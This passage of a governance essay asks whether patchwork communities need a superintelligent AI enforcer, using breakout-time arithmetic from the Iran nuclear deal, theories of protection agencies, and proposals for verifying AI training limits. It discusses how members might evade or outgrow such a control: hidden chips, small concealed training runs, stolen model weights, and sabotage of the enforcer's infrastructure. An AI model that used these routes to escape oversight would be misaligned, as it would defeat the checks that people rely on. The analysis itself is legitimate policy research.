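A centre that cannot compel its strongest members may be unable to protect its weakest ones. Madison came close to conceding this when he reassured the states that if one of them adopted a popular measure hostile to the federal government, it could act at once, and the federal government could undo the measure only with great difficulty, if at all. This is much more comforting to a state that fears the centre than to anyone the measure harms.

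Suppose a member of the Federal Union with a huge nuclear arsenal invades a small neighbour that has none. The United States and Russia each have several thousand nuclear warheads, while France and Britain have a few hundred each. A Union force the size of France's or Britain's could stop most aggressors, but it could not expect to defeat the United States or Russia. It could threaten nuclear retaliation, and its leaders would then have to decide whether to risk a nuclear war for a small country.

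The other members might help, since their forces formally belong to the same Union Security Force. But they could refuse, or leave the Union to stay out of the fight. The small country would then have roughly the protection a military alliance offers today. It could build nuclear weapons, as Yunker's rules allow, but this would increase the risk of leakage and give its neighbours a reason to do the same. Many small communities could not afford a serious deterrent anyway.

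Yunker accepts that these limits would make the Union less effective at first. He sees its founding as one step in a long political evolution and treats general disarmament as a goal for many decades later. Meanwhile, a huge programme of investment in poor countries might close the economic gap with rich ones in about fifty years, which would remove one cause of conflict. More countries would join for the benefits, as Britain did with what became the European Union. It would do little harm if a few stayed out permanently, since the United Nations managed without Switzerland until 2002. If the experiment failed, members could use their right to leave, and the Union would dissolve peacefully.

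Yunker's example was the European Union. Britain voted to leave it in 2016, the year after he published this argument, and left in 2020. Britain's exit counts against his confidence that a successful union keeps attracting members, but it supports his belief that a union can let a large, nuclear-armed member leave without a war.

Yunker's answer is reasonable when failure leaves everyone roughly where they started, but not if a single community's AI could cause a global catastrophe. Switzerland was no threat to others while it stayed outside the United Nations, but a country of the same size with an AI able to design and release a deadly virus would endanger everyone, whether or not it had joined. Gradual growth would also be too slow, because Yunker is thinking in decades and Neyman's fast takeoff leaves a year or two.

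The two guarantees would make it harder for the Union to control dangerous AI. A right to any weapon a member thinks necessary would cover such an AI, and if the Union's inspectors objected, the member could withdraw and keep it. Dissolving the Union peacefully would not solve the problem either, because every former member would keep its AI and nobody would have the authority to inspect it.

The risk also depends on how many communities are armed. Suppose each community with such a system has a one in a thousand chance of causing a global catastrophe in any given year, independently of the others. The yearly risk is then about 0.9 percent with nine communities, the number of nuclear-armed states today, and about 63 percent with a thousand. Nobody knows the true figures, but a patchwork that lets anyone found a new community could easily have far more than nine.

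A defender of Yunker might reply that several countries have had enough nuclear weapons to devastate the world for decades, and have not fought a nuclear war even though nobody could compel them. This is evidence that armed members can restrain themselves. Deudney argues, however, that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 came closer to nuclear use than people once thought, and that luck played a large part in avoiding it. Nuclear weapons are also expensive and hard to make. When a reader of Neyman's post mentioned voluntary inspections between biology laboratories, another replied that these would not help much if the dangerous thing was cheap and easy to create.

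The natural fix is to let members keep ordinary arms and a right to leave, but ban the few technologies that could kill people everywhere. Members would stay bound by that ban even after they left. Somebody would still have to enforce it against the strongest members, and an enforcer able to do that would hold supreme power over the most important matter. The members' ordinary forces might then be of little use against it.

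Two or more AI enforcers could share the task. They would probably agree more readily about a plague than about Taiwan, since a plague would endanger every side. But if one enforcer protected a dangerous project because its own side hoped to gain from it, the others would have to tolerate the project or start a war.

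## The view that no central enforcer is needed

If armed members can restrain a weak centre, perhaps they can also restrain one another, and the patchwork can do without a centre. Writers who hold this view think would-be attackers will hold back if attacking is unprofitable or likely to fail, so they don't assume that every community will be peaceful.

### Realms that deter one another

In *Patchwork* (2008), written under the pen name Mencius Moldbug, the programmer and blogger Curtis Yarvin proposed replacing existing governments with tens of thousands of small sovereign realms, with no body above them to keep the peace. Shareholders would own each realm and run it for profit. Residents would have no vote, but they could leave. Since a realm's main asset is its land, the shareholders would want it to be a place where people will pay to live. Scott Alexander's *Moldbug Sold Out* summarises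 Yarvin's conditions for making this work, which include a board of directors who can remove the ruler at any time and freedom from modern international law.

Peace therefore depends on the realms deterring one another. *Unqualified Reservations*, the website that hosts Yarvin's book, advertises "invincible robot armies, and world peace", although it warns readers not to take everything he writes literally. The two promises are compatible only if the armies are invincible in defence, because an army that was invincible in attack would end the patchwork.

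The profit motive might help, because war damages property the shareholders own. The historian Bret Devereaux (2023), in *Fireside Friday*, argues that conquest is rarely profitable any more. States now ask whether invading a failed neighbour would cost less than sending aid or coping with its refugees, and even then invasion has usually proved the worse choice. Most countries therefore need very little military strength to deter an invasion. He makes an exception for countries whose neighbours have a territorial grievance and might start a foolish war.

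AI could make conquest profitable again. Today, an invader who seizes a modern city needs its people to keep working, and they may refuse. If robots and AI systems did most of the work, the invader might capture the factories and computers intact and not need anyone's cooperation. Shareholders also would not have to send their own children to fight.

The profit motive is also a poor safeguard against alliances. Two realms that plan to divide a third can share the cost of the attack. Realms could also merge without fighting if the owners of one bought another, and a series of such mergers might leave one realm stronger than all the rest. The remaining realms can deter an alliance or merger only if they notice it early and agree to oppose it.

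### When defence is cheaper than attack

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, puts more weight on technology than on profit. His programme is called d/acc, short for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes speeding up technologies that protect people better than they help anyone attack, and avoiding those that require giving a central authority more power. His models are Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia where many people historically lived beyond the reach of states. He contrasts them with medieval lords in castles, who protected people but also ruled them.

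He reasons that decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. He also distrusts central protectors because they may cause the danger themselves. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne.

The earlier example of ten communities, each with 8 units of capability, illustrates the mechanism. If an attacker needs three units to overcome one unit of defence, beating one community takes more than 24 units, so three neighbours acting together would fail and four would succeed. If the attacker needs nine units, even all nine neighbours together would fail. But if half a unit is enough, any community could defeat any other, and each would have a reason to strike first.

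To be safe against everyone else combined, a community needs a defensive advantage at least equal to the number of other communities. That is nine to one in a patchwork of ten, and 999 to one in a patchwork of a thousand. A war of 999 communities against one is unlikely, and some of them would probably help the victim, but a modest defensive advantage only protects a community from its neighbours one at a time and not from a large coalition.

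Defence in this sense differs from deterrence by retaliation, which is the threat to hurt an attacker afterwards. A community that relies on retaliation has to know who attacked it, and its weapons have to survive the first strike. A good air filter, by contrast, works against a virus no matter who released it. Defence also alarms neighbours less, because equipment like air filters can't be used to invade them.

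### What would have to be true of the new weapons

Communities can do without a central enforcer only if even the small and poor ones can afford to defend themselves against every weapon that could destroy them, including weapons that nobody has invented yet.

Buterin illustrates the biological case with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears, and people update their pocket air testers to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine in ordinary medical facilities are due within weeks. Buildings already filter their air, and about 60 percent of people wear a mask when a tester beeps and stay home when they are infected. The outbreak is over in two months.

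Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If air filtering halves this, the number falls to 1.5. If 60 percent of people then take precautions that cut their own transmission by 60 percent, it falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), or 0.96, and the outbreak shrinks. If each person would normally infect six others, the same filtering and precautions would leave the number at 1.92, and the outbreak would keep growing. Someone designing a virus can choose one that beats existing defences, so the defences need a large margin or have to improve very quickly. In 2020, Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Most of the delay came from testing and production, which AI may shorten less than it shortens design.

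Software is more promising for the defender, because a repaired flaw stays repaired and the repair can be copied with almost no effort. In August 2025, DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and fix flaws in software. The systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, but an attacker needs only one of the 27 left unrepaired. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that the advantage can shift from attacker to defender as both invest more. At first, extra effort helps the attacker find holes, but once the defender searches thoroughly enough, few are left. If AI follows this pattern, the patchwork may be safe in the long run but still have to survive a dangerous period first.

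The evidence on whether physical weapons favour defence is mixed. Cheap drones have caused heavy losses among Russian troops trying to advance in Ukraine, which favours defence. But drones can also make a surprise attack cheap. In June 2025 Ukraine hid what it said were 117 drones in lorries and used them to attack bombers at air bases deep inside Russia.

The most demanding condition concerns AI, because AI affects all the others. Communities need defensive AI almost as good as the best AI that anyone could use against them, and a lead of a few months must not let the leader disarm everybody else. Buterin would spread capability widely for this reason. He fears that large companies and governments will stop checking each other and collude against everyone else. In December 2025 he published two essays on these themes, *Balance of power* and *Let a thousand societies bloom*. Yak Collective's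 *Vitalik's Balance of Power and Open Stack Essays* (2026), a summary of a study group's discussion, mentions the limits of applying "software thinking" to physical things. Communities can copy a program easily, but each needs its own chips, power stations and vaccine factories. Spreading capability also spreads the ability to attack, so it makes people safer only where defence already has the advantage.

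### Buterin's own exceptions

Buterin thinks the best argument against his programme is that it may be too slow. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence arrives three years later, people will not have built the defences in time. They would have to slow the dangerous technologies as well as speed up the protective ones.

He would start with legal liability for harm done with AI. Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks would also be liable, which would give them a reason to secure it. But someone has to enforce that liability. A court can do this within a country, but sovereign communities may refuse to recognise each other's courts. Liability also cannot deter a catastrophe that would leave nobody to bring a claim or pay damages.

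If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer hardware, would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which had no military ties. Any one body could stop all the chips by withholding its signature, and nobody could authorise some chips and not others.

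This is a central power, but the signatories could not use it to punish one community or favour another, which makes it much harder to abuse than a night watchman's army. But it would do nothing to stop an invasion. The signatories would also need a way to stop people from making chips without the lock, and the communities most eager to make them might be the most dangerous. Buterin himself warns that attempts to hold back technology reward whoever cheats the most.

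Buterin's many societies would not be fully sovereign, either. In *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025), he wants cultures to compete without violence, and expects most experiments with new laws to happen in zones inside existing countries. One such zone, Próspera in Honduras, has about a hundred residents and pays 12 percent of its tax revenue to the Honduran government. He thinks a new country would need either its neighbours' approval or its own military. The zones avoid this problem because a host state defends them, though it could also abolish them. They show that people can experiment with laws on a small scale, but not that societies can stay at peace without a protector.

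### How many protectors become one

Próspera is also trying out a substitute for ordinary regulation. Residents may do what they like if an insurer agrees to compensate anyone they harm. So far there is only one insurer, and the zone runs it. The experiment is young and other insurers may join, but political philosophers have long debated whether a market in protection can keep more than one serious competitor.

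Nozick argued that in a territory with no government, where people pay private agencies to protect them, one agency would come to dominate. Sooner or later the clients of two agencies quarrel, and the agencies disagree about who is right. If they fight, one may win regularly, and the loser's clients switch to the winner. Or each may win near its own base, and people move or change agencies until there is a border between them. If the agencies are evenly matched, they may tire of expensive battles and agree to accept the rulings of a common court. In all three cases, nearly everyone in a given area ends up under one system of enforcement.

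In most markets the second-best product is still useful, but a client of the second-strongest protection agency may have no protection against clients of the strongest. People therefore have a reason to join whichever agency is already strongest, which makes it stronger still.

A few people never joined the dominant agency and punish wrongdoers themselves. The agency then forbids them to use methods it considers unreliable against its clients. Nozick thinks it owes them compensation, which it can provide by protecting them too. By then the agency is very nearly a minimal state.

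The case with a border matters most for a patchwork because it leaves many protectors in place, much like Yarvin's realms or the present world of countries. It lasts as long as each protector is stronger at home than away. Distances between stars might preserve that advantage, but on Earth, software and long-range weapons can reach almost anywhere. If AI removes this advantage, it becomes more likely that one protector will defeat the rest or that all of them will submit to a common court.

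### Cooperating without colluding

The economist Tyler Cowen examined the common court in *Law as a Public Good* (1992). Agencies that want to avoid fighting need agreed ways to settle disputes. They also need a way to deal with an outlaw agency that ignores the rulings, such as refusing to do business with it or fighting it together. But the established agencies can use the same methods against an honest newcomer that offers better service at a lower price. If they refuse to arbitrate with the newcomer, its clients cannot get their claims recognised, so the clients leave. The established agencies can then raise their prices, and together they become something like a state.

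Cowen and Daniel Sutter generalised this in *The Costs of Cooperation* (1999). Agencies that cannot cooperate will fight, but agencies that can cooperate well enough to keep the peace can also cooperate to exploit everyone else.

David Friedman, an economist who favours a society without government, answered Cowen in *Law as a Private Good* (1994). He thinks each pair of agencies would settle disputes through its own contract, with no need for a single network that could shut a newcomer out. Each existing agency would gain by reaching its own agreement with the newcomer. He had also argued in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973) that two or three agencies might conspire to become a government, but that with 10,000 of them, customers could hire another agency to protect them from the conspirators.

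Having many agencies makes collusion harder, which helps his case, but it also makes his contracts harder to arrange. Ten thousand agencies form almost 50 million pairs. Many of those pairs would rarely have a dispute, but agencies would still save a great deal of trouble by adopting common rules and a few common courts, which would recreate Cowen's network. The number of agencies also depends on how large an agency must be to protect its clients well. If AI gives a big advantage to whoever has the most computing power, the number may be closer to three than to 10,000.

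Bryan Caplan and Edward Stringham, also economists, argue differently in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (2003). They distinguish agreements that each side wants to keep anyway from agreements that each side is tempted to break. Banks, for example, agree on how to clear payments because a bank that used its own system would lose customers. If they also agreed to charge high fees, each bank would be tempted to undercut the others. Boycotting an agency that breaks its word is the first kind of agreement, since nobody wants to deal with a cheat. Keeping prices high and excluding an honest newcomer are the second kind. So agencies may be able to keep the peace and still fail to form a cartel.

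This is a good reply to the claim that cooperation always leads to collusion, but it is less convincing about organisations with armies. A bank that undercuts a cartel risks losing business, whereas a protection agency that does so may risk an attack by the other members. Caplan and Stringham could answer that fighting is expensive and each member would rather leave it to the others. That is true if defence is cheap, because punishing the defector would cost more than the cartel earns, but if attack is cheap, the threat is credible and the cartel can hold together by force.

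Friedman concedes that defence against foreign states is a harder problem than crime. An army that protects a territory also protects the people in it who refuse to pay, so too few may pay. If nobody could find a voluntary way to fund defence, he would not try to abolish that last piece of government.

The case for doing without an enforcer depends on defence staying easier than attack, and the members of a patchwork cannot simply decide that it will. A discovery in one laboratory could shift the balance towards attack for all of them. A central power would then probably form again, either because one community defeated the others or because several agreed to rule together. Unlike a night watchman, it would have no agreed limits on its power, and the communities it ruled might be too weak to impose any.

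## How large a lead the enforcer needs and whether it can keep it

If defence does not stay easier than attack, something has to stop any community that grows strong enough to conquer the rest. An enforcer can do this only while it is well ahead of the communities. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman expects staying ahead to be easy because the enforcer will be by far the most capable AI and will make sure it remains so. This assumes that the enforcer detects challengers early and can stop them with little effort.

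In the simplest case, one community arms and the others stay out of it. The outcome then depends on how many times stronger the enforcer is at the start, how fast the community catches up, and how long the enforcer takes to notice and stop it. So a tenfold lead is ample against a community that needs ten years to catch up, but of little use against one that needs a week.

### The condition for stability

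Breakout time is the time a community needs, once it starts to break its cap, to become too strong to stop. The enforcer can rely on stopping the community only if

detection time + response time < breakout time.

Detection time runs from the first breach until the enforcer is sure enough to act. Response time covers everything after that, including any warning, any court appeal and the operation itself. Breakout usually ends when the enforcer loses its decisive advantage, well before the community is as strong as the enforcer.

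Suppose each community is capped at 10 percent of the enforcer's capability, and the enforcer will no longer fight a community that has reached 50 percent. A cheating community doubles its capability every two months, while the enforcer doubles its own every four. In four months the community grows fourfold and the enforcer twofold, so the community's capability relative to the enforcer's doubles. Rising fivefold, from 10 to 50 percent, takes 4 × log₂(5), or about nine months. If the enforcer needs three months to detect the breach and four to respond, it has about two months to spare. Under a cap of 25 percent, the community reaches 50 percent in only four months, and the enforcer's response comes three months too late.

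The same assumptions give the highest cap that an enforcer could allow for a given delay:

| Detection plus response | Highest cap | Lead over a member at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 4 times |
| 8 months | 12.5% | 8 times |
| 12 months | about 6% | 16 times |
| 24 months | about 0.8% | 128 times |

Every four months of delay doubles the lead that the enforcer needs. Better inspection shortens the delay, so it can replace a good deal of superior force. An enforcer that cut its delay from two years to one could let its members be eight times as strong. On these numbers, a single member could safely keep a tenth of its arms, the share that worried Clark and Sohn, unless the enforcer took more than nine months to act.

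The enforcer has to plan for bad cases as well as typical ones. If it usually detects a breach in three months but takes a year in one case out of ten, then one attempt in ten succeeds under the 10 percent cap, which is too many for an order that is supposed to last for centuries.

### Leads measured in months

If both sides double their capability every D months, an enforcer that is R times stronger has a head start of D × log₂(R) months. With a doubling time of 4 months and a tenfold lead, the community has today the capability the enforcer had about 13 months ago. A hundredfold lead gives a head start of about 27 months.

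If capability doubles every D months, a head start of L months makes the enforcer 2 to the power L/D times stronger. A six-month head start makes it 2.8 times stronger if capability doubles every four months, and 64 times stronger if it doubles every month. This is why a fast takeoff, which Neyman assumes, could make the first ASI supreme even if its builders were only slightly ahead. But fast growth also shortens breakout. When capability doubles every month, a tenfold lead equals a head start of only 3.3 months. Inspectors, judges and lorries may be no faster than before, so the enforcer might start with an enormous lead and still be too slow to stop a cheat.

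If there is no cap, a community can also catch up openly, without breaking a rule, by growing faster than the enforcer for long enough. Suppose the enforcer starts ten times stronger and grows 30 percent a year, while the community grows 60 percent. The ratio of their strengths shrinks by a factor of 1.6/1.3, or about 1.23, every year, and the community draws level after ln(10)/ln(1.6/1.3), or about 11 years. If the enforcer is no longer willing to fight once the community reaches half its strength, it has a little under eight years. Starting a hundred times stronger would delay parity only to about 22 years. No lead survives a permanent difference in growth rates, so the enforcer must either grow as fast as its fastest-growing member or hold every member to a relative cap.

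### What breakout meant for Iran

Nuclear inspectors have worked with a version of this condition for decades. They usually define breakout time as the time a country needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explained how to calculate it in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, written during negotiations over the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme.

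Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope U-235, and a weapon needs uranium that is more than 90 percent U-235. Enriching enough for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Iran was running about 9,000 centrifuges, each of which did up to one unit a year, so it needed about six to seven months. Starting from its stock of partly enriched uranium would have cut that to three months, and also switching on its 9,000 idle machines would have cut it to four to six weeks.

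Negotiators could therefore lengthen the breakout time by removing machines or material, and they did both. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) reports that the deal allowed Iran to enrich with only 5,060 of its oldest type of centrifuge for ten years, and to stockpile only 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas for fifteen. By Heinonen's arithmetic, 5,060 machines working from natural uranium would need just under 12 months. That roughly matches the promise by John Kerry, then US Secretary of State, that the deal would extend breakout time from "about two months" to "a minimum of a year", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015).

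The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in May 2019. The later estimates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

| Period | Estimated time to enrich uranium for one weapon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2013 interim deal | 2 to 3 months | Arms Control Association |
| Under the 2015 deal | about 12 months | Arms Control Association |
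| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | as little as one week | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2025 | probably less than one week | Congressional Research Service |

Going back to the deal would not have restored the full year, according to US officials cited by the Congressional Research Service, because Iran had learned to run more sophisticated centrifuges and would keep that knowledge. Heinonen had already noted that some centrifuges under development might be ten to twenty times as efficient as the old ones. At ten times the efficiency, 5,060 machines would need little more than a month. A limit on the number of machines protects less as the machines improve, and limits on AI chips have the same weakness. The deal's limits were also temporary and were due to start expiring in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

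The year was supposed to leave time for other countries to act. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* divides the deal into three parts that match the three terms of the condition: restrictions to slow a breakout, inspections to detect it promptly and a mechanism to punish it. Heinonen estimated how much of the year detection would take. If Iran cheated openly, inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran tried to hide its work, inspectors would depend on environmental samples. The first results would take at least two months and a second round at least another month, leaving only three or four months to act.

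Iran could also cheat gradually. Under the 2013 interim deal, it was supposed to keep its stock of low-enriched gas below 7.5 tons, and Heinonen found no later IAEA report in which the stock was that low. He called this "creep-out". In a "sneak-out", a country would use secret plants, perhaps to finish enriching material from a declared one. A cheater can choose whichever method takes longest to detect, so an enforcer that measured its delay by open violations would set its cap too loosely.

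During the talks, the International Crisis Group was less worried about the length of breakout, arguing that countries able to strike Iran's facilities would gain little from having 12 or 24 months instead of six. That is correct if they detect a breach quickly, since an air strike takes only days, but Heinonen doubted that detection would be quick. The Crisis Group also pointed out that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years and Iran had not rushed to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association stresses that breakout measures a country's capability rather than its intent. A challenge to an enforcer could therefore succeed if a condition fails, but one may never come.

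Nuclear breakout also ends at an earlier stage than breakout from an enforcer would, when a country has enough enriched uranium for a weapon. The country still has to build the weapon, which former US officials thought would take Iran about a year. According to leaked reports, an Israeli assessment in 2020 estimated six months for the material and about two years for a finished bomb. One untested bomb would also be a weak deterrent, so Iran could probably have been stopped for some time after its official breakout. The margin may be smaller with AI, because a newly trained model can start work immediately on the chips used to train it, though building any weapons it designed would still take time.

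Force can also delay a weapons programme less than its users hope. In 2026, the Miami Herald reported that US intelligence still thought Iran would need up to a year to build a nuclear weapon, the same estimate as after the American and Israeli attack of summer 2025, despite two months of another war. An enforcer that destroys a community's data centres may likewise leave its researchers, stolen files and hidden chips untouched.

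### An unbeatable force still needs a strategy

Western governments in the early 1960s wanted a peace force that would grow, as countries disarmed, until no state could challenge it. In his *Foreword* (1963) to a collection of essays on international forces, Lincoln Bloomfield traces the policy to US Secretary of State Christian Herter in 1960 and suspects that the governments adopted it without fully understanding what it implied.

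In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling asked how an international armed force should deal with industrial countries that had once had nuclear weapons and could build them again. He did not expect anyone to find an ideal strategy, since it was hard enough to find one for the United States or the Soviet Union in the familiar world of armed rivals. According to *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force*, he also said that the force would need a strategy built into its organisation, and that countries would therefore make the choice of strategy a central issue in world politics.

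The longer an AI enforcer takes to respond to a suspected breach, the lower the cap must be. Suppose it learns that a community is training a forbidden system. It could cut off the power that day, demand an explanation first, or wait for a court. A community with an innocent explanation would much prefer the court. But Heinonen warned that a country could spend many months disputing what counts as a breach, and on the earlier numbers, six extra months would force the enforcer to lower the cap by almost two-thirds. Members that want a fair hearing before the enforcer acts have to either accept a lower cap or let the enforcer freeze the disputed work during the hearing.

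A supreme force can also lose its lead in a single attack. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), Schelling recalls that the United States took about two decades to make its nuclear forces reasonably safe against surprise attack. For instance, it spread out its Minuteman missiles so that no single enemy weapon could destroy more than one. He criticised later proposals to store warheads away from their missiles, because an enemy could then disable a weapon by hitting the missile, the warhead or the transport between them.

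An AI enforcer's lead depends on how much of its strength would survive an attack, relative to the community's strength. The enforcer would need chips, electricity, cooling and communications, and losing any one of these might stop it. If all 100 units of its strength were in one place, a community with 8 units and a good saboteur might leave it with nothing. If it spread them equally over 20 separate sites, losing five sites would leave it with 75 units.

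### Rearming in a disarmed world

A cap on weapons does not remove the ability to make them. In 1976 Schelling asked whether India, which had tested a nuclear device, really "had" the bomb. He compared this to asking whether Switzerland has an army, and answered that it didn't really, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. A proper description of a country's nuclear strength would need to include a schedule of how many weapons it could produce and by when. The United States took about five years to build its first two, while India, with experience, might now need a few weeks.

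The same kind of schedule would describe a community under an enforcer better than a list of its weapons. Two communities might both have 8 units today, but one could have 50 within a month because it owns idle chip factories and has trained similar systems before. An equal cap would be far too loose for that community or needlessly strict for the other.

Schelling used the idea in 2009 to question the goal of abolishing nuclear weapons. He argued that a disarmed world would be "a nervous world", in which every former nuclear power would keep plans to rebuild its arsenal at short notice. If a major war seemed likely, each would expect the others to rearm and would race to do it first. The winner might bomb its rivals' facilities or demand that they admit its inspectors. He thought earlier inspections could not rule out such a race, because enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer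 compartment of his refrigerator.

Alex Bollfrass, then a researcher at the Stimson Center in Washington, replied in two blog posts. In *Freezer Burn, Part I* (Bollfrass, 2009), he distinguished hiding old nuclear material, making new material in secret and seizing material that was under inspection. Inspectors would notice a seizure immediately. He thought they would probably find a secret plant fairly soon, as they had found every covert programme up to then. Only the nine nuclear-armed countries could hide old material, and most of them had so little that inspectors could check their declarations with considerable accuracy. But the United States and Russia had produced so much during the Cold War that even thorough checks would leave several hundred bombs' worth in doubt.

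Heinonen is more pessimistic about the same history, citing a Soviet centrifuge programme that escaped detection for years and surprises in Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea. Both men can be right, because every programme might be found eventually but some of them too late. Bollfrass also concedes that the United States knew about the South African, Israeli and Pakistani programmes while they were under way, and that the world may not have acted on them. Detection was good enough in those cases, but the response never came. An AI enforcer that follows fixed instructions might respond more reliably than governments that had reasons not to act.

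For the American and Russian stocks, Bollfrass borrowed a remedy from a 1996 paper by the physicist Steve Fetter. Countries should exchange records and start checking them long before they disarm, while they have thousands of warheads and little reason to lie. The same advice applies well to AI chips. If the world had 20 million powerful chips when an enforcer took over, and the enforcer's inventory was accurate to within 1 percent, up to 200,000 chips could be unaccounted for. An inventory that began at the factories years earlier, before a hidden chip was worth much, would miss fewer.

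In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) also denied that a few bombs would let their owner rule the world. He argued that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but that countries lose wars when their armies are defeated. Governments that had agreed to disarm would have set up a system for responding quickly with conventional forces, so a cheat would gain little and its rivals would have less reason to panic.

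Bollfrass's reply is persuasive for a world with a strong and prompt enforcer. He and Schelling differ most on this point, since Schelling's countries can rely only on their own rearmament. But Bollfrass's argument about small arsenals may not apply to AI. Unlike a bomb, an AI system that is good at research can help build its successor, so a small lead might grow while the others were still deciding what to do.

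### How far behind the followers are today

The AI industry gives some idea of how quickly followers catch up. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the overall leader by about three months on average, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute gave a range of four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

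If capability doubled every four months, a three-month lag would mean a lead of only 1.7 times, and an eight-month lag would mean a lead of four times. Even the longer lag would be enough only if the enforcer could detect and stop a breach within four months.

These lags are a poor measure of military power, though. A benchmark score measures how well a model answers questions or completes tasks, not how many copies its owner can run or whether the owner has factories and drones. A country with a slightly worse model and a hundred times as many chips might be much stronger. The published lag may also be shorter than the real one, because companies can keep their best models private for months or because developers of open models tune them to do well on popular tests. Followers can also learn from the leader's products, for example by training on its model's answers, so an enforcer that did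 not sell access to its best system would be harder to catch up with.

Followers also benefit from better methods. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the requirement would fall about 180-fold in five years. A system that once took 10,000 chips would take about 55 chips, which would fit in one room and use about as much electricity as a few dozen homes. Satellites and electricity companies can easily spot the larger project but would probably miss the smaller one.

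Small projects may gain less than this suggests. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that much of the improvement in algorithms came from methods that help most at large scale, so small models had improved much more slowly than people had assumed.

The hidden room is also less of a threat to the enforcer's supremacy than it first seems, because it contains only what the leaders had five years ago, and an enforcer that kept improving would be far ahead by then. The room is much more dangerous if that older system could already design a virus. Falling compute needs therefore weaken absolute caps, which have to keep everyone from having certain abilities, more than relative caps, which only have to keep members well behind the enforcer.

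### Checking a limit on AI training

A limit on training is useful only if the enforcer can check it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for countries to check one another's large AI projects. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower protections. Some of the technology does not exist yet, and nobody has tested all of it against someone determined to cheat.

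Several independent checks are much better than one. If each had an even chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it only once in 64 attempts. But three of the six are checks on chips, which work only if inspectors know where the chips are. If a community hid a stock of chips, the chance of missing it would rise to one in eight, even if the people-based checks worked as well as before. The report is mainly about projects with thousands of advanced chips, so it helps less with the room of 55.

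*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, proposes much lower limits to deal with small projects. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, to keep them in monitored facilities. An H100 can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them do about 2 × 10²³ a year. Someone cheating with 16 unmonitored H100s would need about five years to reach the banned level.

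That is a comfortable breakout time if training methods do not improve. If the compute requirement halves every eight months, however, a cheat who waited two years would need only an eighth as much computing, which 16 chips could do in under eight months. The proposal therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Inspectors would find that harder to enforce than a limit on chips, since a researcher can work out a new method on a whiteboard. The enforcer could instead lower the limit every year, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

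### What helps the enforcer and what helps its members

The enforcer's best advantage is that it can inspect every community's work, while each community knows only its own in detail. If it audits their training runs, as Neyman proposes, it may learn from all of their discoveries and use the best ones. It also starts with the most computing power, so it can run more experiments and more copies of its best system. It can use that system to help develop its successor, which may let it grow faster than anyone else.

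Neyman wants each new version of the enforcer to be aligned, and the time spent checking this makes its lead harder to keep. If the enforcer needs three months to build a version and another three to check it, a community that builds at the same speed but skips the check can improve twice as often. The enforcer could check faster as it became more capable, or work on the next version while checking the last. It should not skip the check to stay ahead, because a powerful enforcer with the wrong aims would be worse than most of the communities it is trying to restrain.

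A member community can catch up fastest by stealing the enforcer's AI model. The weights of a present-day model fit on a few hard drives, and a community that stole them would skip years of research. It would still need chips to run the model, so the enforcer's lead would shrink to its lead in hardware. An enforcer with a hundred times as many chips could run a hundred times as many copies. The enforcer should therefore own far more chips than any member, even if it thinks its software is unbeatable, and limit how quickly a member can acquire more.

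Communities can also specialise. An enforcer with 100 units of resources that has to guard against 20 kinds of attack might put 5 into each. A community with only 10 units could put them all into one kind and have twice the enforcer's strength there. The enforcer can move its resources to meet the threat only if it identifies the threat in time, and a laboratory is much harder to spot than an army.

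## Whether the enforcer and a rising community would fight

An enforcer that can still stop a rising community has to decide whether to. A war would harm both, so they have good reason to agree on terms instead. They may fight anyway, because the terms that would suit both depend on a promise that the community will have no reason to keep once it is strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

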